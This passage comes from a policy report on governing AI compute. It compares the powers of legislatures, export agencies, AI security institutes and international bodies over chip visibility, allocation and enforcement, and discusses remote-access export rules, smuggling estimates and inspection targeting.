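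| August 2025 | EU: notification of large models under the AI Act | Visibility | A legal route to information about models, but little about clusters | In force |
| January 2026 | California: SB 53 | Visibility | Public information about models and risks, but not the amount of compute | In force |
| January 2026 | US: case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China | Allocation, with visibility as a condition | Almost none by late February 2026, when Nvidia had no revenue from the sales | Final rule since January 2026 |
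| 2026 | UK: AIRR Open Access round | Allocation | Allocation of up to 8 million GPU hours, plus records of their use | Running |
| November 2026 | US: remote access rule | All three | Too early to tell; existing operators have until February 2027 to get licences | In force as an interim rule; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

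## Which public bodies have the power to carry out each function?

National legislatures have the widest powers over compute, but they rely on agencies to use most of those powers. No agency carries out all three functions well. BIS can refuse an export licence for AI chips, but has no general power over what American companies train on chips in the US. The UK's AI Security Institute can test a company's new model if the company agrees, but can't delay its release.

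The grades in the table describe legal authority. "Strong" means a body can act on its own across most of its field. "Limited" means its power covers only a narrow part of that field. "By consent" means companies or countries must agree first.

| Public body | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement | Main limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National legislatures | Strong | Strong | Strong | Slow, and others must apply their laws |
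| Export-control agencies | Limited | Strong | Strong | Few inspectors |
| Defence ministries | Limited | Strong | None | Little say over civilian AI |
| Science funders | Limited | Strong | Limited | A small share of the world's chips |
| AI security institutes | By consent | Limited | None | Companies can refuse |
| EU AI Office | Strong | None | Strong | New powers and a small staff |
| US states | Limited | Limited | Limited | Federal opposition |
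| Countries that host AI data centres | Strong | Limited | Strong | Poor records of who has what |
| Countries that host none | None | Limited | Limited | Little bargaining power |
| International bodies | By consent | Limited | None, except the UN Security Council | Members' consent |

A legislature can create a reporting duty, pay for a supercomputer or make smuggling a crime. Congress may soon take a more direct part in allocation. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of AI chips to rival countries, much as it can block arms sales. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have cleared it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. Such efforts often fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on chips bound for China.

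The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has strong powers of allocation and enforcement because it grants export licences and can penalise companies that ship without one. It has less visibility into the domestic market, since chips sold within the US need no export licence. A defence ministry can put its own orders first, but it can't fine a developer for a forbidden training run. Science funders fully control who uses their machines and can pause a project, but they have no authority over private clusters.

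The EU AI Office can demand information about models, and the European Commission can fine their providers. The Office has no power over allocation because the AI Act doesn't let it distribute chips, while EuroHPC awards time on Europe's public supercomputers. US states can require safety reports, fine developers and build public clusters, but the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign trade, so California couldn't run its own export controls. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

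### Does US export law cover rented compute?

BIS's strong rating for allocation depends partly on whether it has the legal power to regulate chip rentals, which is unsettled. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and renting out a chip doesn't obviously fit any of these.

For years BIS advised that the export regulations didn't cover the provision of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS (2009) explained in a letter to a company that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, and so didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS added that sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions could still be an export. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries,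 or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS restated its general position in a later opinion about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department can license and penalise. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, if the commerce secretary decides it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval.

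The November 2026 rule covers data centres abroad, but the bill's definition doesn't require the chip to be outside the United States. Commerce could therefore use the bill against a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia. But the Senate hasn't passed the bill, and it isn't among the three that Eastland lists. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

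The government issued the November rule without waiting for the bill. WilmerHale finds this notable because BIS had supported the bill, apparently believing it needed a new law.

The government can argue that the rule still controls hardware. BIS has long controlled goods according to their use, and the rule counts a later change of use as a transfer. On this view, the 2009 letter was right that renting out compute isn't an export, but the chips can still need a licence.

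An operator could reply that signing a new customer adds only a service, because the same company still has the same chips in the same building. The House vote also suggests that many lawmakers thought the power was missing, although courts usually give little weight to what one Congress thinks an earlier one meant. The government's case seems strongest when a supplier knows about the restricted use before it ships the chips, weaker when a foreign operator changes its customers years later, and weakest for rentals that companies arranged under the old advice.

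The rule requires existing operators to get a licence within 90 days, but WilmerHale points out that it doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would exempt them from.

A court may take a long time to settle any of this. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which helps challengers. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for judicial review. A company would probably have to sue and show that BIS had clearly exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution, or else break the rule and raise the argument in its defence. Companies that need BIS licences for other business have good reason to avoid both suing the agency and breaking its rules.

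BIS has a stronger legal basis for imposing conditions when a sale already needs a licence, because it can refuse the sale altogether. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires the final recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). This approach doesn't cover chips that companies exported years ago without a licence.

### Other legal challenges

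Reporting and know-your-customer laws raise constitutional questions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker. A law that gave officials immediate access to cloud companies' customer records could fail for the same reason, though lawmakers could fix this by adding a right of review.

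Trade secrets have some protection too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A developer could cite that precedent if officials published its training plans, but it would help much less if foreign spies stole them.

Companies may also argue that compulsory public reports violate their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A report on a model's safety is closer to an ordinary product disclosure, so SB 53 may be easier to defend.

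If a legislature writes a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, into a law, only the legislature can change it. If the law is vague and an agency chooses the number, a company can argue that the agency had no power to do so. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI favour giving an agency express power to update the definition.

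### Who has the staff and the skill?

The bodies best equipped to test AI models often have the weakest legal powers. By its own account, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. BIS's staff of under 600 have traditionally licensed goods and investigated shipments. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also work on research policy and on helping European companies adopt AI. The Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, which partly makes up for its small staff.

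Companies may give the British institute a model before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The institute's staff test whether the model can help with tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons, and the company can fix problems before the public gets access. But no law requires the company to hand over the model, reveal how much compute it used or wait for the results. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most leading developers had not yet given the institute access before release, months after agreeing in principle to testing, though several have done so since.

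Ansari notes that this voluntary approach avoids thresholds that go out of date but offers no way to check compliance if a developer stops cooperating.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a standards agency that doesn't regulate companies. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year, far less than the British institute receives. CAISI needs a developer's permission to test a model that exists only on the developer's servers. It doesn't need permission when a model's weights are public, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models.

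Some tests require facilities that neither institute has. A tester has to know nuclear weapons secrets to judge whether a model reveals them, so the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has worked with Anthropic on such tests, also by agreement.

Even with a very good test of a model, officials can't tell how many operations went into training it or where the chips were. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. The EU AI Office could demand the supporting documents, but the British institute could only ask for them.

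### Which countries have the chips?

A country with data centres on its territory can regulate them directly, which gives it more options than a country without any. Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins studied this difference in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They took a census of where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips to the public and which chips were available in each place, and interviewed experts about the reasons for the pattern.

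*Compute North vs. Compute South* sorts countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips advanced enough to be useful for training. "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models. "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud chips for AI.

*The New York Times* published newer figures from the same Oxford researchers in June 2025. They checked the websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found AI computing hubs in only 32 countries, about 16% of the world's countries. American companies operated 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A hub outside the United States and China is therefore usually operated by a foreign company.

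These figures count places where customers can rent chips, and a hub with 50,000 chips counts the same as one with 500. They also leave out private clusters and smaller cloud companies, so a country in the "desert" may still have some AI chips.

Foreign ownership makes little difference to visibility. The host government can read the electricity meter, send inspectors and require the operator to declare its chips. It can also enforce its laws at the site by cutting the power, seizing servers or prosecuting local managers. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would receive servers. Prosecutors could use ordinary fraud law, so they didn't need an export control on AI chips.

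The host has more difficulty with allocation. It could grant planning permission only if the owner reserves a tenth of the capacity for local researchers, but the owner might build elsewhere. Seizing the chips wouldn't help much, because the owner can move its work to another country and the host would still need foreign suppliers for repairs and replacements.

The host country also shares authority with the United States, because the November rule applies to chips already running abroad. A Malaysian operator could therefore violate American law by signing a Chinese customer, even if the deal is legal in Malaysia. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in evasion. The threat of a ban gives host countries a reason to enforce American rules.

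A country without AI data centres has no hardware to inspect, but it can still regulate the models companies sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers trained them. A small country that made the same demands might lose access to the models. It can buy computing time abroad for its researchers and punish local people who misuse AI, but it has no authority over the foreign cluster they use.

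### What would an international body need?

To provide visibility, an international body would need its members to declare their chips and large clusters, and to let inspectors check the declarations. The nearest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out around 3,000 inspections a year at more than 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations. No international body has similar rights over AI data centres. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its 40 members assess published evidence and can't demand a company's records.

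The number of inspectors is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an agency visited 200 large data centres four times a year, with three inspectors spending five days on each visit, it would need 12,000 working days. At 150 days in the field per inspector each year, that would take only 80 inspectors. Persuading governments to admit them would be much harder, as would giving them a reliable way to check what the chips had done. Ansari argues that the equipment need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tried, as with the IAEA's seals.

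To allocate compute, a body would need its own compute or a say in its members' exports. EuroHPC has its own compute, but only for Europe and its partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, comes closest to having a say in exports. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides whether to grant a licence. The lists change only by consensus among the members, which include Russia but not China.

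Enforcement is the hardest function to give to an international body. The IAEA can't punish a country that breaks its commitments, so it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and in principle it could do so over AI. But the United States and China can both veto its decisions, and they have most of the world's known AI compute. Sanctions also have a mixed record. North Korea, for example, has been under them for two decades and still has nuclear weapons.

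Researchers have proposed new institutions to fill these gaps. Ansari describes a plan by Haydn Belfield that combines national rules based on compute, an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, a treaty on secure chips and a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI. The agency would contribute most to visibility, and the treaty could make access to chips depend on accepting inspections. No government has set up any of the international parts.

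The United States and China have agreed to much less. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Axios and Reuters mention no right to inspect data centres, exchange of chip records or limit on training, so the agreement as they describe it gives neither government a way to check what the other tells it.

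## Can allocation or enforcement work without visibility?

Allocation and enforcement can both work without visibility, but mostly by treating every user alike. The usual claim is that a government can't penalise a violation it doesn't know about, or direct compute to users it can't identify. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that regulators struggle to detect violations when they depend on companies' own reports, and that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the draft of the EU's AI Act had developed robust spot checks. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" for the largest training runs and warn that "enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention".

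Measures that single out a company or a project need visibility, but officials can apply a measure to all chips, or to all chips going to one place, without knowing who the users are.

### Three grades of dependence

Some measures are impossible without visibility. A regulator can't fine a developer for a training run it doesn't know about. It can't cap each customer's rented compute without knowing how much each customer rents, or reserve computing time for safety research without knowing what applicants plan to do.

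Other measures work without much visibility, but less accurately. Inspectors who choose sites at random will sometimes find a violation. Licensing officers can judge a buyer from its application alone, though they will refuse some harmless buyers and approve some smugglers. The Bureau of Industry and Security already works largely this way. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 financial year but completed only 54 checks on buyers before shipment, or roughly one for every 565 applications.

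A few measures work without information about users. A tax credit for chip factories increases the supply of compute, whoever buys it. A production quota, a ban on sales to one country and a limit built into every chip all restrict compute without distinguishing between individual users. Officials still need to know how many chips a factory makes, where a shipment is going or whether the built-in limit works, but they can get most of that from a handful of manufacturers and exporters.

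How much visibility a measure needs depends on its aim. If a government wants to reduce a rival country's total compute, it can ban all chip sales to that country without knowing who the buyers are. If it only wants to keep chips from that country's army, it needs to tell military buyers from civilian ones. A general ban is a crude substitute for that knowledge because it also blocks sales to civilians.

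### What a rule without names costs

Quotas, bans by destination and built-in limits restrict more users so that officials don't have to identify them. These measures block some harmless work and, less obviously, miss some violations.

Suppose that two in every 100 AI chips would go to dangerous projects and a quota halves production. If the cut fell equally on every use, harmless projects would lose 49 chips for every one lost by dangerous projects. The real ratio could be worse, since a rich developer can outbid a university. The quota also does not affect existing chips, so anyone who already has a large cluster can still do a dangerous training run.

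An export ban based on destination blocks a country's hospitals and universities as well as its army, and it gives officials little idea of how often people break it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

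Epoch's method shows why the range is so wide. Its researchers added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted doubtful allegations, then allowed for undiscovered cases by assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion had been detected. (A footnote gives the upper figure as 60%.) Three years into the ban, they still had to base their central guess of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells, gave a similar total with an even wider range.

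Limits built into chips are the hardest case for the usual claim that enforcement needs visibility, because they would stop a violation without anyone finding the violator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor that would block any operation taking a training run above a set total of compute. Splitting the run into parts wouldn't evade the limit, because the processor would also block merging the parts if their combined total was too high.

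To do this, the processor needs records of the earlier work. The design therefore still collects information about users, but keeps it on the device instead of sending it to a regulator. Like any compute threshold, the limit would stop large harmless models and let small dangerous ones through, and it wouldn't affect older chips. Somebody would also have to check that owners hadn't tampered with the processor, which would again require inspections. Ansari finds that existing policies relying on hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without showing that they are.

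### What a warning signal adds to ten inspections

Most enforcement falls in the middle grade, where information improves accuracy. Suppose a country has 100 large clusters, five of which are breaking a rule, and an agency can inspect ten. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.5 violators on average and has a 58% chance of finding none.

Now suppose the agency has a warning signal, such as a mismatch between the chips a company declares and the electricity it uses. The signal flags 80% of violators and 10% of everyone else:

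5 × 0.8 + 95 × 0.1 = 4 + 9.5 = 13.5 clusters flagged

About 30% of the flagged clusters are violators, so inspecting ten of them will find about three. The agency would need to inspect 59 clusters chosen at random to find as many.

The gain shrinks quickly if the signal flags more innocent clusters:

| Violators flagged | Others flagged | Clusters flagged | Violators found in ten inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
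| 80% | 10% | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 23 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 40% | 42 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the signal is worthless because it flags violators no more often than anyone else. As long as it flags at least ten clusters, only the ratio between the two percentages matters. A signal that flags 40% of violators and 10% of the rest therefore leads to 1.7 finds, as in the second row. If violators learn to avoid the signal and halve their chance of being flagged, the number of finds falls as much as it would if false alarms doubled.

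The example assumes that an inspector always recognises a violation. It also leaves unflagged clusters with no risk of a visit, so anyone who knows how the signal works could evade inspection. If the agency used two of its ten visits on randomly chosen unflagged clusters, it would find 2.4 violators on average instead of 3.0, a moderate loss given that no operator could then be sure of avoiding a visit.

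Timing matters for the same reason. *Recursive Inspection Games*, published in 2014, builds on a classic problem in which an inspector has a limited number of visits and the other side can count them. In the simplest case, the agency has one visit to use over two months. If it always visits in the first month, the operator can safely break the rules in the second, and if it always saves the visit, the operator can safely break them in the first. If the operator would gain as much from getting away with a violation as it would lose from being caught, the agency does best to visit in the first month with a probability of one in three.

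### How well do real inspectors choose?

The evidence on targeting is better for workplace safety than for compute. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US programme that allocated some safety inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. The paper estimates that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where a visit would do the most good. That gain, at most a doubling, is well below the sixfold gain from the strong signal above and closer to the gain in the table's third row, though preventing injuries isn't the same as finding violators.

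The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) examined how BIS staff chose which exports to check for diversion to Russia and Belarus. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the agency's guide to high-risk transactions, and none carried out a risk assessment. They worked through millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets.

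Of 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 financial years, 38 (5.6%) found signs of a violation and 94 were inconclusive, for instance because the inspector couldn't find the company. Specialists had picked these shipments as risky, but nobody knows what share of all shipments broke the rules, so the 5.6% rate can't show whether their selection beat random choice. Checking some shipments at random would give BIS a baseline.

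Useful signals can come from sources other than the users. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though differences in how the two countries classify servers could explain part of it. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, which may be why importers declared goods that exporters had hidden.

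An agency could use the trade figures to decide to look harder at Malaysia, but not to choose which company to visit. Comparing company records can be more specific. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and Nvidia says it accounted for every chip, so the difference justifies an investigation but doesn't prove diversion.

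### What visibility needs from the other two

Information also depends on penalties and control over chips. French employers reported their headcounts more accurately when they could be fined for false entries, and there is no obvious reason AI developers would behave differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that inspectors need a clear rule to check against, because otherwise they can't tell what counts as a violation.

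Governments can also require information in return for access to chips, as BIS did with the data centres it approved abroad. In 2025 the United States agreed to offer the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to advanced chips under security conditions. Such conditions can include reports and inspections. A government gets no information this way if the chips don't sell, as happened at first with the H200 in China.

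The table shows what each function supplies to the others. The diagonal shows how a function can also strengthen itself.

| | For visibility | For allocation | For enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility supplies** | A second record to check the first against | Knowledge of who needs compute and what they would do with it | Suspects, and evidence for a penalty |
| **Allocation supplies** | Application forms, usage records and a reward for reporting | Future bargaining power, if chips arrive in instalments | Something to withhold from violators |
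| **Enforcement supplies** | Penalties for false or missing reports | A deterrent to reselling or misusing chips | Fewer violations, which leaves more time for each case |

A failure in one function can also weaken the others. Suppose the strong signal in the inspection example relies partly on company reports, and violators stop filing them because they expect restrictions. If the signal then flags 40% of violators instead of 80%, each violator's chance of being found falls from 59% to 35%. In the earlier reporting model, with restrictions that cost a company $500 million, the fine needed to make truthful reporting the less expensive choice would rise from about $340 million to about $940 million. If the law caps fines between those amounts, companies that used to report truthfully have a reason to stop, which would weaken the signal further.

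Weak enforcement can damage allocation too. When a foreign buyer fails a BIS check, staff should put it on a watch list so that licensing officers examine its future applications more closely. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 13 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong where staff hadn't done this. Licensing officers therefore lacked information their own agency had collected.

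### Should a government build visibility first?

Visibility makes allocation and enforcement more accurate, and reporting alone doesn't block anyone's training run. Records take time to build, so a government that starts counting chips only in an emergency will have to choose between guesswork and a very broad ban. The United States, for example, restricted chips by destination in 2022 but didn't require suppliers to ask about remote users until 2026.

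Verification may be affordable even for a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspecting the most advanced AI chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or roughly the same, where "roughly" means up to ten times as much. It suggests that a combination of methods could detect at least 90% of attempted violations. The methods include instruments inside chip factories and a waiting period before owners can destroy old chips, so governments would have to agree to much more than visits to data centres.

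More information is useful only if it covers the routes that violators would choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 20% of secret data centres, the system's detection rate is about 20%. Catching 99% of forbidden runs in declared data centres would change almost nothing, while finding 40% of secret data centres would double the detection rate. This assumes that a secret site costs no more to use than a declared one. In practice it would cost more, which helps the regulator somewhat.

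One objection to starting with visibility is that information changes little if nobody acts on it. The audit of BIS's China checks supports this. In the 2024 financial year, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. These were exports of all kinds, not just chips. Of the 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. BIS had never carried out 23 of them and had left the other 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because their case system can't send reminders.

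More checks would have made that backlog longer. But the results were still useful, since BIS followed up on the 13 failed checks once the auditors pointed them out. Its immediate problem was a lack of supervision, which is easier to fix than a lack of information. The agency accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

The other objection is that visibility makes later control more likely. A government could use a chip register made for statistics to identify whose chips to seize. Moving from visibility to control would be even easier with hardware that can verify claims about workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that such a device could probably enforce rules about workloads as well, and that whoever sets the rules could then exert great power over users with very little effort. A later government could change the rules through a software update, whatever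 its predecessor had promised.

But officials who know little about users may turn to quotas and bans by destination, which restrict far more people. A company with nothing to hide could reasonably prefer a reporting duty to a ban on its whole country. The objection is strongest against monitoring built into chips and weakest against reports on the few largest training runs, which officials can't use to disable chips remotely.

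Al Ramiah and colleagues would rather build technical limits, tracking and legal rules together. They compare the three to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. That may be right for a worldwide pause, which would fail if a few developers could evade it, but it is poor advice for a government acting now, because the technical limits don't exist yet. That government could start with reports on the largest clusters and training runs, as long as it also sets penalties for false reports and hires people to read the reports. It could add random inspections early to find out how many violations the reports miss.
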